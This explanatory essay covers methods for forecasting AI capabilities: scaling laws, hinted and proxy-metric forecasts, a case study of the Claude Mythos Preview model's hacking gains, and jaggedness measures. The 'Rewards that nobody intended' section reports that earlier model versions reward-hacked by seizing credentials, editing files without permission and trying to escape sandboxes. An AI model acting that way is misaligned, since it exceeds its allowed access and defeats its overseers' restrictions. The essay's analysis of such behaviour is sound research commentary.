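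Smoother scoring, the remedy for artificial jumps, does not solve this problem. The Brier score avoids the all-or-nothing rule in step 4, but it still depends on the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not restore the link with compute. The fluctuations also don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the all-or-nothing score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option.

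The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, so the wrong ones might be forecastable too. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether such trends could be extrapolated. The explanation also applies most directly to multiple-choice tests. Planning a cyberattack doesn't involve choosing from listed options, so that skill may be hard to forecast for other reasons.

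### Fitting the score directly

Some later results are more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit a curve straight from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. If a model scored 50% and α were 0.2, the formula would predict about 62% for a model with 6.7 times the compute.

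The team, based at Apple, fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was about 2 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, with about half a point on SciQ, a science test, and 5.6 points on the GSM8K word problems. The more common approach forecasts a measure of loss first and then converts it to accuracy. In the team's comparison, that approach had an average error of 4 to 5 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct fit, even though its curves often matched the smaller models better. According to the team, the second step magnifies errors from the first.

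These results are compatible with the problem at step 3, because a benchmark score averages many questions and 6.7 times the compute is a small extrapolation. The team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method does not address a skill that every small model still lacks.

Which skills a model learns also depends on its training data. When the researchers trained similar models only on C4, a collection of web text, scores on general questions still followed the curve, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. This is some evidence against the strongest form of premise 2, since anyone who knew what was in the two datasets could have guessed which models would learn to program. Knowing what is in a dataset is less helpful for forecasting a skill such as deception, which a model could learn from many kinds of text.

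### Forecasting a skill that small models lack

If every small model scores zero, the scores contain no trend to extrapolate. Several groups have tried to forecast the skill from other evidence instead.

Ruan and colleagues (2024) forecast skills using models that other developers have already released, a method known as observational scaling laws. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as inferring an underlying scale of capability from the models' benchmark scores. A forecaster can then use a model's position on that scale to estimate how it will do on a particular task. This avoids training a new series of models, but the paper notes that most such approaches need a family of models at several sizes or a broad set of models with better than trivial scores. The method also assumes that the skill being forecast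 rises and falls with the others, and whether dangerous skills follow this general factor is an open question.

Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tune small models, which means training the finished models further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning can lift a small model's score above zero. They vary the number of examples and fit a curve that includes this number as a variable, then use the curve to estimate how a larger model would do without fine-tuning.

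Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, apply the same idea without changing the models, by giving them part of the answer. In one version, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. In another, it includes the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. The researchers vary the amount of help, H, and fit one curve to all the results. Leaving out the floor and ceiling that they add, it is:

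accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute or parameter count, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the βs are fitted constants. The formula treats help as a substitute for scale. If a hint improves small models as much as ten times the compute would, the researchers can use the small models' scores with the hint to estimate how a larger model will score without it. They make this forecast by setting H to zero.

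Their best test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with one recipe at many sizes. Without hints, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. The scaling law that used hints, fitted only to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the score of a model with a thousand times that compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

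Hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several other model families, on mathematics problems and a set of very difficult exam questions. Some of that gap comes from ordinary curves that missed badly. One, fitted to two small models, predicted a score near 100% for a model that got 12%.

The thousandfold forecast used the version with a stronger model as a helper. The two versions that only put hints in the prompt were each inaccurate beyond about ten times the compute, although averaging them helped because they erred in opposite directions. Forecasts were also more accurate when most model sizes were trained with several random seeds, though few developers would want to train every model in a series three times. Over nine forecasts, the helper version's average error was 3.3 points with the extra seeds and 10.2 points with only the original seeds, when most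 sizes had just one.

Patel and colleagues show the model an expert's solution, rather than asking it to solve the problem, and record how well its predictions match each successive token. One measure is how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, and another is how uncertain the model is. By weighting the tokens in different ways, such as giving more weight to rare ones, the researchers get 80 candidate measures, which they call proxy metrics. A model may predict more and more of the expert's steps even if it never completes a solution itself.

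To test this, they followed OLMo-3-7B through pretraining. They fitted curves to data from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the model's accuracy after 1.4 million, about 18 times as far. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error was 2.4 points for forecasts from the proxies, 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxies gave the best forecast on five of the ten. On an easier set of science questions, the forecast from the loss was much more accurate, with an error of 0.1 points against 4.9 for the proxies.

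This forecast covers one model as its training continues, which is useful to a company that wants to know early whether a run is producing a worrying skill. It does not show that the same curves would predict a larger model's development. For hard reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated the proxies rather than accuracy. They did so to about four times the compute, with an average error of about 3% of each proxy's range.

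### Better models without a forecast of skills

Lourie and colleagues studied how small the experiments used to forecast loss can be. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The laws worked, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the model. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw a rough one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. The laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, but beyond that, small sampling errors grew until separate estimates disagreed widely.

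Like Du and colleagues, Lourie and colleagues treat models with equal loss as about equally capable, and they cite evidence that this holds across different designs. As long as the data stay fixed, a design that reaches a given loss with less compute should also produce every skill with less compute. Lourie and colleagues say that a researcher who wants only to improve a model can therefore rely on the loss and does not need to predict the model's capabilities. This is good for developers but less so for safety, because a company can keep making better models without ever learning to forecast what they will be able to do.

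### Training after pretraining, and skills without a test

Most of these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining. That mattered less in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results seemed to come mainly from pretraining and that later training on human feedback did not significantly change them. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and a curve fitted to pretraining alone cannot show how much that will change the results. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later stages of training can change benchmark scores and may need different formulas.

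Van Adrichem and colleagues included finished Qwen and Gemma models, which had been through later training, but compared them by number of parameters. Their forecasts therefore concern a larger model from the same family, not the effect of giving one model more reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues came closer to forecasting that effect. They tracked OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training after pretraining and predicted the proxies nearly twice as far ahead, a modest distance, with an average error of about 4% of the proxies' range. The proxies correlated well with accuracy at those checkpoints, but the researchers did not forecast accuracy itself.

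Outside reinforcement learning, every method for forecasting a particular skill starts with a test of that skill. OpenAI's forecast of coding skill, for example, required HumanEval. Fitting benchmark scores directly requires scores that are already above chance, proxy measures require expert solutions, and methods that give the model hints require worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the help. With these, a forecaster can often estimate when a model will reach a certain score or how much a larger model will gain, but can't use the methods to find out which skills to test.

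It may still be possible to forecast dangerous skills that people already suspect. A safety team worried about cyberattacks could take a record of a successful attack, give small models the first part, and see how much of it they need to finish the attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest hints of this kind for long tasks but have not tried them, and they have not tested hinting on safety evaluations. Hinting would probably be harder to use for a long deception, which could succeed in many different ways. For a skill that nobody has thought of, the team would have no solution to take hints from, so a model could acquire it even if all the company's forecasts were correct.

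## Skills that training did not target: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Premise 1 holds that scale adds skills beyond those that developers target. Test scores can't establish this by themselves, because a skill that developers trained on purpose can improve from one model to the next in the same way as a skill they got by accident. Telling them apart takes three questions about the training:

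1. Did the developers reward the skill, for example by building practice tasks that required it?
2. Did they deliberately add data that teaches it?
3. Did they train the simpler skills that it combines?

A skill is untargeted if the developers neither set out to reward it nor added data for it. An untargeted skill is less surprising if they trained its components. If a company trains a model to program and to read technical manuals, it should not be very surprising that the model can program an unfamiliar device, even though no one aimed at that. It would be much more surprising if the same training made the model good at telling when people are lying.

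Three-digit addition in GPT-3 counts as an untargeted skill because, as Wei and colleagues noted, developers had not explicitly included such tasks. The training text must still have contained some sums, and the model lowered its loss by predicting their answers.

Chess is probably not an example of a skill that training did not target. Later GPT models played better than earlier ones, which looked like an effect of scale. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, attributes the improvement to chess data added to the training set. If he is right, the developers targeted chess, and a graph of chess skill against model size would mislead anyone who did not know about the data. Outsiders rarely know, because companies publish little about their training data.

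### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

The most important recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company gave it only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. In this kind of hacking, an attacker first finds a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and then develops an exploit (a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent).

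Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They describe the skills as a consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at repairing flaws. On this account, Anthropic trained the general skills that hacking draws on, but did not reward hacking itself or add data for it.

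Rewarding a model for finding and fixing bugs teaches it much of what an attacker needs to know, but a company might not count this as "explicitly" training it to attack software. Mythos Preview's training data also included text about hacking. When the researchers asked it to exploit some flaws that were already public, it occasionally referred to published guides to exploiting them. Such guides are all over the web, so a model can learn from them even if no developer chose to include them.

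### How large the gain was

The best-known figure comes from a test on the Firefox web browser. Mythos Preview developed working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. According to the system card, a technical report Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, the researchers ran the model five times on each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in one version of Firefox. Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 72% of these 250 trials and partly in another 29 trials.

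The two results come from similar but not identical setups. In both, the model attacked a copy of the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. But Opus 4.6's two successes date from before Anthropic turned the task into a standard test, and "several hundred" is not an exact count, so dividing 181 by two would give a meaningless ratio. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the standard test, and Mythos Preview did far better, so the gap is real.

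Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful Firefox exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. In all, it could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. A smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, scored higher after the removal than before. Anthropic guesses that in the first test it had identified the two best bugs but failed to exploit them, which left less time for the bugs it could exploit.

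Tests that outside researchers built show a similar gain. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities that researchers at several universities assembled with help from AI companies. With the same prompts and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard tools. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, but the academics behind ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

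Part of the jump probably comes from counting only finished exploits. Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-level scale. At the two lowest levels, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes, a little more than double the 250 to 275 or so that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced. At the highest level, full control of the program, the older models produced none and Mythos Preview produced ten. The lower-level results are a large improvement in something the older models could already do.

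### The rival account

AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that general improvement is the main cause. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (Beren, 2026), he suspects that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks and that this produced most of the gain. He calls the idea "highly speculative" and says he has no inside information.

He first argues that hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, because there is an enormous amount of existing software to practise on and a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic had already built practice environments for programming, so adding hacking would have been a natural next step. The company had also tested its models' hacking skills for safety reasons and could have turned those tests into training tasks without much work.

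Beren's evidence is that Mythos Preview improved hugely at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things, with other companies' models still ahead on some tests. He thinks a larger pretraining run produces broad, modest gains. When one skill improves far more than the others, he writes, the usual cause is targeted data and practice tasks, as happened with competition mathematics and programming. He sees another sign of targeted training in the model's sharp improvement at tracing connections through very long inputs, a skill he suspects Anthropic trained with artificial exercises.

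The uneven profile is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could come from an even improvement in the underlying skills. Success rates compound over the steps of an exploit, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If general training raised the success rate of each of 30 steps from 86% to 99%, the success rate of the whole exploit would rise from about 1% to 74%, which is close to what happened on Firefox. The same improvement would barely show on a test of one-step questions that older models already answered well. The improvement would still have to be large, since the error rate per step falls from 14% to 1% in this example.

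The argument also conflates the claim that training on hacking tasks would produce the skill with the claim that Anthropic used such training. Beren makes a good case for the first claim, and predicts that others could use the same method to give existing open models similar skills within about a year. If someone does, it will show that the method is sufficient, but Anthropic could still have produced the skill another way.

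### How far hacking ran ahead of everything else

Both accounts depend on how much the hacking gain stood out. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tries to measure this. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For this analysis, it built the Cyber-ECI, a version based on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025.

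Mythos Preview came out about 7 months ahead of the trend line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but much of the apparent closeness between the two models comes from how early comparisons were run. Several used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, and some used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to partners in April.

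A lead of 7 months means that the trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. People who followed hacking scores had good reason to expect such a model, but at a later date, so the case is evidence for premise 2 only about timing. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were already testing for this skill, and AISI called the model a step up in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving".

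Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI measure exploit development, and the evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations and found 142% more in April than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

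So finding flaws and exploiting them improved at different rates, although most people would call both skills hacking. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In either model, a score for finding flaws would have been a poor predictor of skill at developing exploits.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, said Mythos Preview was near the existing trend on the general ECI. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports that Marcus also described the model as tuned to particular things, not as a giant advance towards general intelligence. If its general ability was on trend and its hacking was 7 months ahead, something specific to hacking probably happened in training, which favours Beren's account.

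Anthropic's own figures give less support to the special-training explanation. The company calculates a version of the ECI for its models, and its system card reports an upward bend at Mythos Preview, though the size of the bend varied a lot with the choice of data and method. Anthropic credits the bend to specific advances by human researchers but does not describe them. It later put the model about 5.8 points above its earlier trend of roughly 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Five months is well within the interval around Epoch AI's figure of 7 months. On these numbers, hacking may have improved only slightly faster than everything else, which would leave little for special training to explain.

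The two trend lines use different models and different tests, so a gap of two months between them means little. Anthropic also has an interest in saying that it did not train the model to hack, because an unintended skill is a better advertisement for the model's general ability and less embarrassing for a company that emphasizes safety.

### Models that Anthropic says it kept away from hacking

Anthropic's later models provide better evidence. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills during training. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company "intentionally avoided" training that model, released in July, on hacking tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. This is a stronger statement than "did not explicitly train", the wording used for Mythos Preview, because it describes a decision to leave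 those tasks out.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 compares the model with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview. The Firefox test has the same design as before, with 250 trials. The open-source test again grades attempts on a five-level scale, this time from about 830 starting points.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
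| Firefox: at least partial success | 69% | 87% | 90% |
| Open-source projects: any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The most informative comparison for premise 1 is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic says it avoided training either model on hacking tasks, yet working exploits on Firefox rose from 22 to 131, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a model's exploit development can improve suddenly without training in it, which weakens the inference that Mythos Preview's similar spike came from such training.

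The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gives Beren's account some support. By Anthropic's account, Opus 5 beat every other model on one difficult programming benchmark and came within half a percent of the best score on another. It is also nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. If hacking skill followed programming skill, the two models should have been about level at developing exploits, but Mythos 5 was well ahead. The gap has lasted, since Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests.

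Training on hacking would explain this gap, and Anthropic's mention of leaving such training out of the Opus models suggests that it may have included it for the Mythos models. But Mythos 5 may also be a larger model, or may be better at sustained work that programming benchmarks don't measure. The gap also depends on the test. AISI found early versions of Opus 5 about as capable as the Mythos models on simulated network attacks.

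General ability also matters. Sonnet 5, a weaker model, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench, and Anthropic attributes the hacking skill it does have to general capabilities rather than targeted training. Leaving hacking out of training therefore had very different results in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and a company that relied on this omission to keep its models safe would have been wrong about Opus 5.

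### Rewards that nobody intended

Training can also reward a skill by accident. A model learning to program works inside a restricted computer system, and sometimes the quickest way to finish the task is to get around the restrictions. Because the reward depends only on the result, the model can earn it that way. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward in a way its developers did not intend.

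There are signs that this happened with Mythos Preview. The system card describes earlier versions of the model that searched for passwords and other credentials they had not been given, edited files without permission, and tried to escape the restricted systems they ran in. Anthropic believes these were attempts to finish a user's task by unwanted means. It also says it had seen loosely similar forms of reward hacking while monitoring training.

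Even if such episodes were rare, a large training run could contain many of them. If a run included 100 million attempts and the model earned its reward by getting past a restriction in one out of every 10,000, it would have broken in successfully 10,000 times. It might not learn much from this, because repeating one easy trick teaches very little. The training might also make the model more willing to break rules without making it much better at doing so. That would be a change in propensity, whereas the exploit tests measure capability. Developing a browser exploit is also much harder than most ways of getting past a badly configured restriction.

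If accidental rewards did contribute, both accounts would be partly right. Training would have rewarded hacking, as Beren supposes, but Anthropic could still truthfully say that it had not set out to teach hacking. The skill would still count as untargeted under the definition used here, because no one aimed at it. Accidental rewards are also more worrying than simple spillover from programming, since the developers might not discover what they had been rewarding until the model was finished.

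### What would settle the question

Anthropic's training records would largely settle whether training targeted Mythos Preview's hacking skills. They would show whether any practice task rewarded an exploit, how many tasks involved finding or fixing security flaws, and how often the model earned a reward by breaking a restriction. An outside auditor could check this without publishing the tasks. The auditor would still have to decide where ordinary debugging ends and hacking begins, and that decision could change the conclusion.

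Records would show what the training contained but not how much each part contributed. To measure that, researchers would need an ablation, which means repeating the training with one part removed. They could take a copy of Mythos Preview from the end of pretraining and put it through the later stages once with the security tasks and once without. If the two models developed exploits equally well, the security tasks could not have been the cause. Ideally, they would run each version several times, given how much luck affected whether small models learned a skill in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. That would be very expensive for a model this large. A smaller model would be cheaper but might not be able to develop exploits with or without the security tasks.

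It would cost much less to test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If exploit development improved steadily alongside programming, that would favour Anthropic's explanation, while a sharp rise soon after security tasks entered the training would favour Beren's. Epoch AI's comparison of two versions already gives a hint, since the early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5 and the April version was far stronger. If the early checkpoint came after pretraining, much of the skill must have come from the later stages. But reinforcement learning on either ordinary programming or hacking could have had that effect.

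If Anthropic is right, Mythos Preview is a clear and unusually serious example for premise 1, because the model is very good at a dangerous skill that its training did not target. But hacking is closely related to programming, and a developer who trains a model to understand and repair complicated software should expect it to get better at breaking software too. The example does not show that the same training would produce a less related skill, such as manipulating people.

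If Beren is right, Mythos Preview resembles the chess case, and its spike in exploit development is evidence about what developers choose to train. Even then, the spike might partly support premise 1. Beren thinks that models have much unused capacity, that reinforcement learning is very good at bringing it out, and that Anthropic's models already had enough programming skill to start learning from hacking tasks. If a small amount of practice was enough, much of the ability must already have been there without anyone having targeted it. Anthropic's training produced most of the skill if the practice had to be extensive.

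Opus 5 supports Premise 1 whichever account of Mythos Preview is right. Its 131 working exploits are the best evidence so far that a dangerous skill can grow quickly in a model whose developer was trying not to teach it. This evidence depends on Anthropic's own description of how it trained the model.

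## Uneven capability profiles and what they imply for danger

Opus 5 became much better at developing exploits even though Anthropic says it kept hacking tasks out of the training. If one skill can jump like this without the others, a system may be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another. That would support premise 5, since a score on one skill would be a poor guide to the rest. It would also be somewhat reassuring, because most serious harms require several skills and an uneven system may well lack one of them.

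### From Moravec's paradox to jaggedness

A capability profile lists a system's scores on many separate skills without averaging them. A system counts as jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Being better at some things than others isn't enough, because people have uneven profiles too. A system that wins mathematics contests but can't tell the time is jagged, because almost everyone who wins mathematics contests can tell the time.

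In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that AI systems could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with perception. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the term "jaggedness" for this unevenness to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose 2023 study of knowledge workers' productivity found that the tasks AI could take over were not the ones people would have guessed from how difficult they seemed.

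The Indian Express credits Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence". In 2024, he wrote that AI does some things extremely well by human standards and fails catastrophically at others, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. But neither jaggedness nor the odd order in which AI skills arrived shows that those skills are uncorrelated.

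### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness. They start by choosing a list of skills, which could be cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people actually use AI for. They then compare the model with people on each one:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The fraction is a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model scores above or below the human average. The rest of the formula clips the z-score to between −C and C so that one vastly superhuman skill does not outweigh the others. The researchers suggest C = 3.

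The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ(z′ − z̄′)² ]

N is the number of skills and z̄′ is the average of the clipped scores. J is zero if a model is above people by the same amount at every skill, or below them by the same amount at every skill.

The paper works through an example with two Google models. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics contest marked out of 15, with a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.20 on the contest, a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, a z-score of −1.02.

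| | Mathematics score | z′ | Visual puzzle score | z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two skills, J is half the gap between their z-scores. J fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues use this to illustrate the method and leave real measurements to later research. Two tasks are too few to show that Gemini's whole profile was becoming smoother.

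Both tests in the example also have a maximum score, a problem that a longer list of tasks would not fix. The maximum on the contest is 15, which limits the z-score to about 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that. The highest possible z-score on the puzzles is about 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of about 0.47, however much better it was at mathematics than at puzzles. As models approach the top of such tests, J will tend to fall even if their underlying skills are becoming more uneven.

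The mathematics baseline also comes from people whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle baseline comes from a more ordinary sample. Compared with ordinary adults, the models would have a much larger lead in mathematics, and both values of J would be higher.

For judging danger, the more serious limitation is that J treats peaks and valleys alike. A model that matches the human average on nine skills and is three standard deviations above it on a tenth, deception, has a J of 0.9. So does a model that matches the average on nine skills and is three standard deviations below it at reading clocks. Only the full profile distinguishes them, which is a good reason to publish it with the index.

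A human baseline also can't be used to score skills that humans lack. No person can coordinate a thousand copies of themselves, for example, so there is no human average to subtract or spread to divide by. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks can break the calculation, and that a list based on human cognition may lead researchers to overlook non-human skills. People are least likely to think of testing these skills, so the index is weakest for the skills where premise 4 is most worrying.

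### Profiles in 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives the best-known recent contrast in AI capabilities. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 of 42 points. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The survey also reports that robots succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in one simulated test of handling objects but at only 12% of real household tasks.

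These contrasts compare the best results on different tests, which may come from different systems. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller picture of individual models. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and scores models out of 10 on each.

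| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total doubled, but three domains did not change. The largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, which rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, a change the totals alone do not show. This domain includes planning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe), both of which are on the list of dangerous reasoning in premise 3. The scores depend on human judgment, though, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders might reach different ones.

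The weaknesses of leading chatbots became harder to describe during 2026. Early that year, when a software engineer said he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, leading chatbots told him to walk. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that by November the gaps no longer showed up as simple errors or hallucinations. He had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and considers it almost an AGI by his own definition, which covers most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer.

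One of Mollick's tests was to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors in it. The first version was accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It could fix each problem in minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself.

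Mollick's tests are anecdotes from one experienced user, and he admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or a vague request. A test of professional work gives broadly similar results. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has models do 50 tax assignments using 1,789 files of client records. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed in 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed in 4.8%. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits.

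The tax result probably exaggerates the gap. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria, so a model could do most of the work correctly and still fail nearly every time. The result also can't show how uneven the models' abilities are without scores for human accountants on the same assignments. Surge AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in tests that models fail. Even so, a model that can take over a browser but often can't produce a reliable tax return has a mix of strengths and weaknesses that few people have.

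### Why skills come out uneven

One likely cause of uneven capabilities is that developers can reward some skills much more easily than others. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code, but it can't easily assess whether a website about poetry is joyless. The weaknesses Mollick found are what we would expect from this explanation. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged, though they have not tested this.

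Scores on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* suggest that extended reasoning, which helps so much with mathematics, does not help some models read clocks and may hurt. An earlier copy of the leaderboard lists two versions of a large Qwen model from Alibaba. The version that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the one that reasons at length first scored 14.4%. Similarly, GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8%, while the version set to reason the most scored 11.1%. These are only two pairs, and the versions may differ in other ways.

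The choice of training data also matters, as Bhatia (2026) shows in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, using a model small enough to understand completely. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space, and the player slides the tiles into numerical order. Bhatia generated a million random starting positions, solved each with an algorithm, and trained the language model from scratch to predict the moves.

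The model then solved 99.9% of random puzzles it had not seen. It could not have memorised them, because there are more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle one move from completion, it made a few wrong moves and then tried an illegal one. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

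The model failed on easy puzzles because it had seen almost none in training. Bhatia had trained it on randomly scrambled puzzles, and only about one in three million of those can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. People learn easy puzzles first, so they would expect anyone who can solve hard ones to solve easy ones too. A tester who made the same assumption and checked only easy puzzles would have concluded that this model could not play at all.

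Large language models learn from far more varied data, so their gaps should be less extreme. They still have gaps where people rarely write things down. The internet contains a lot of code and comparatively little about what happens in the physical world, which may be part of why AI is better at programming than at housework.

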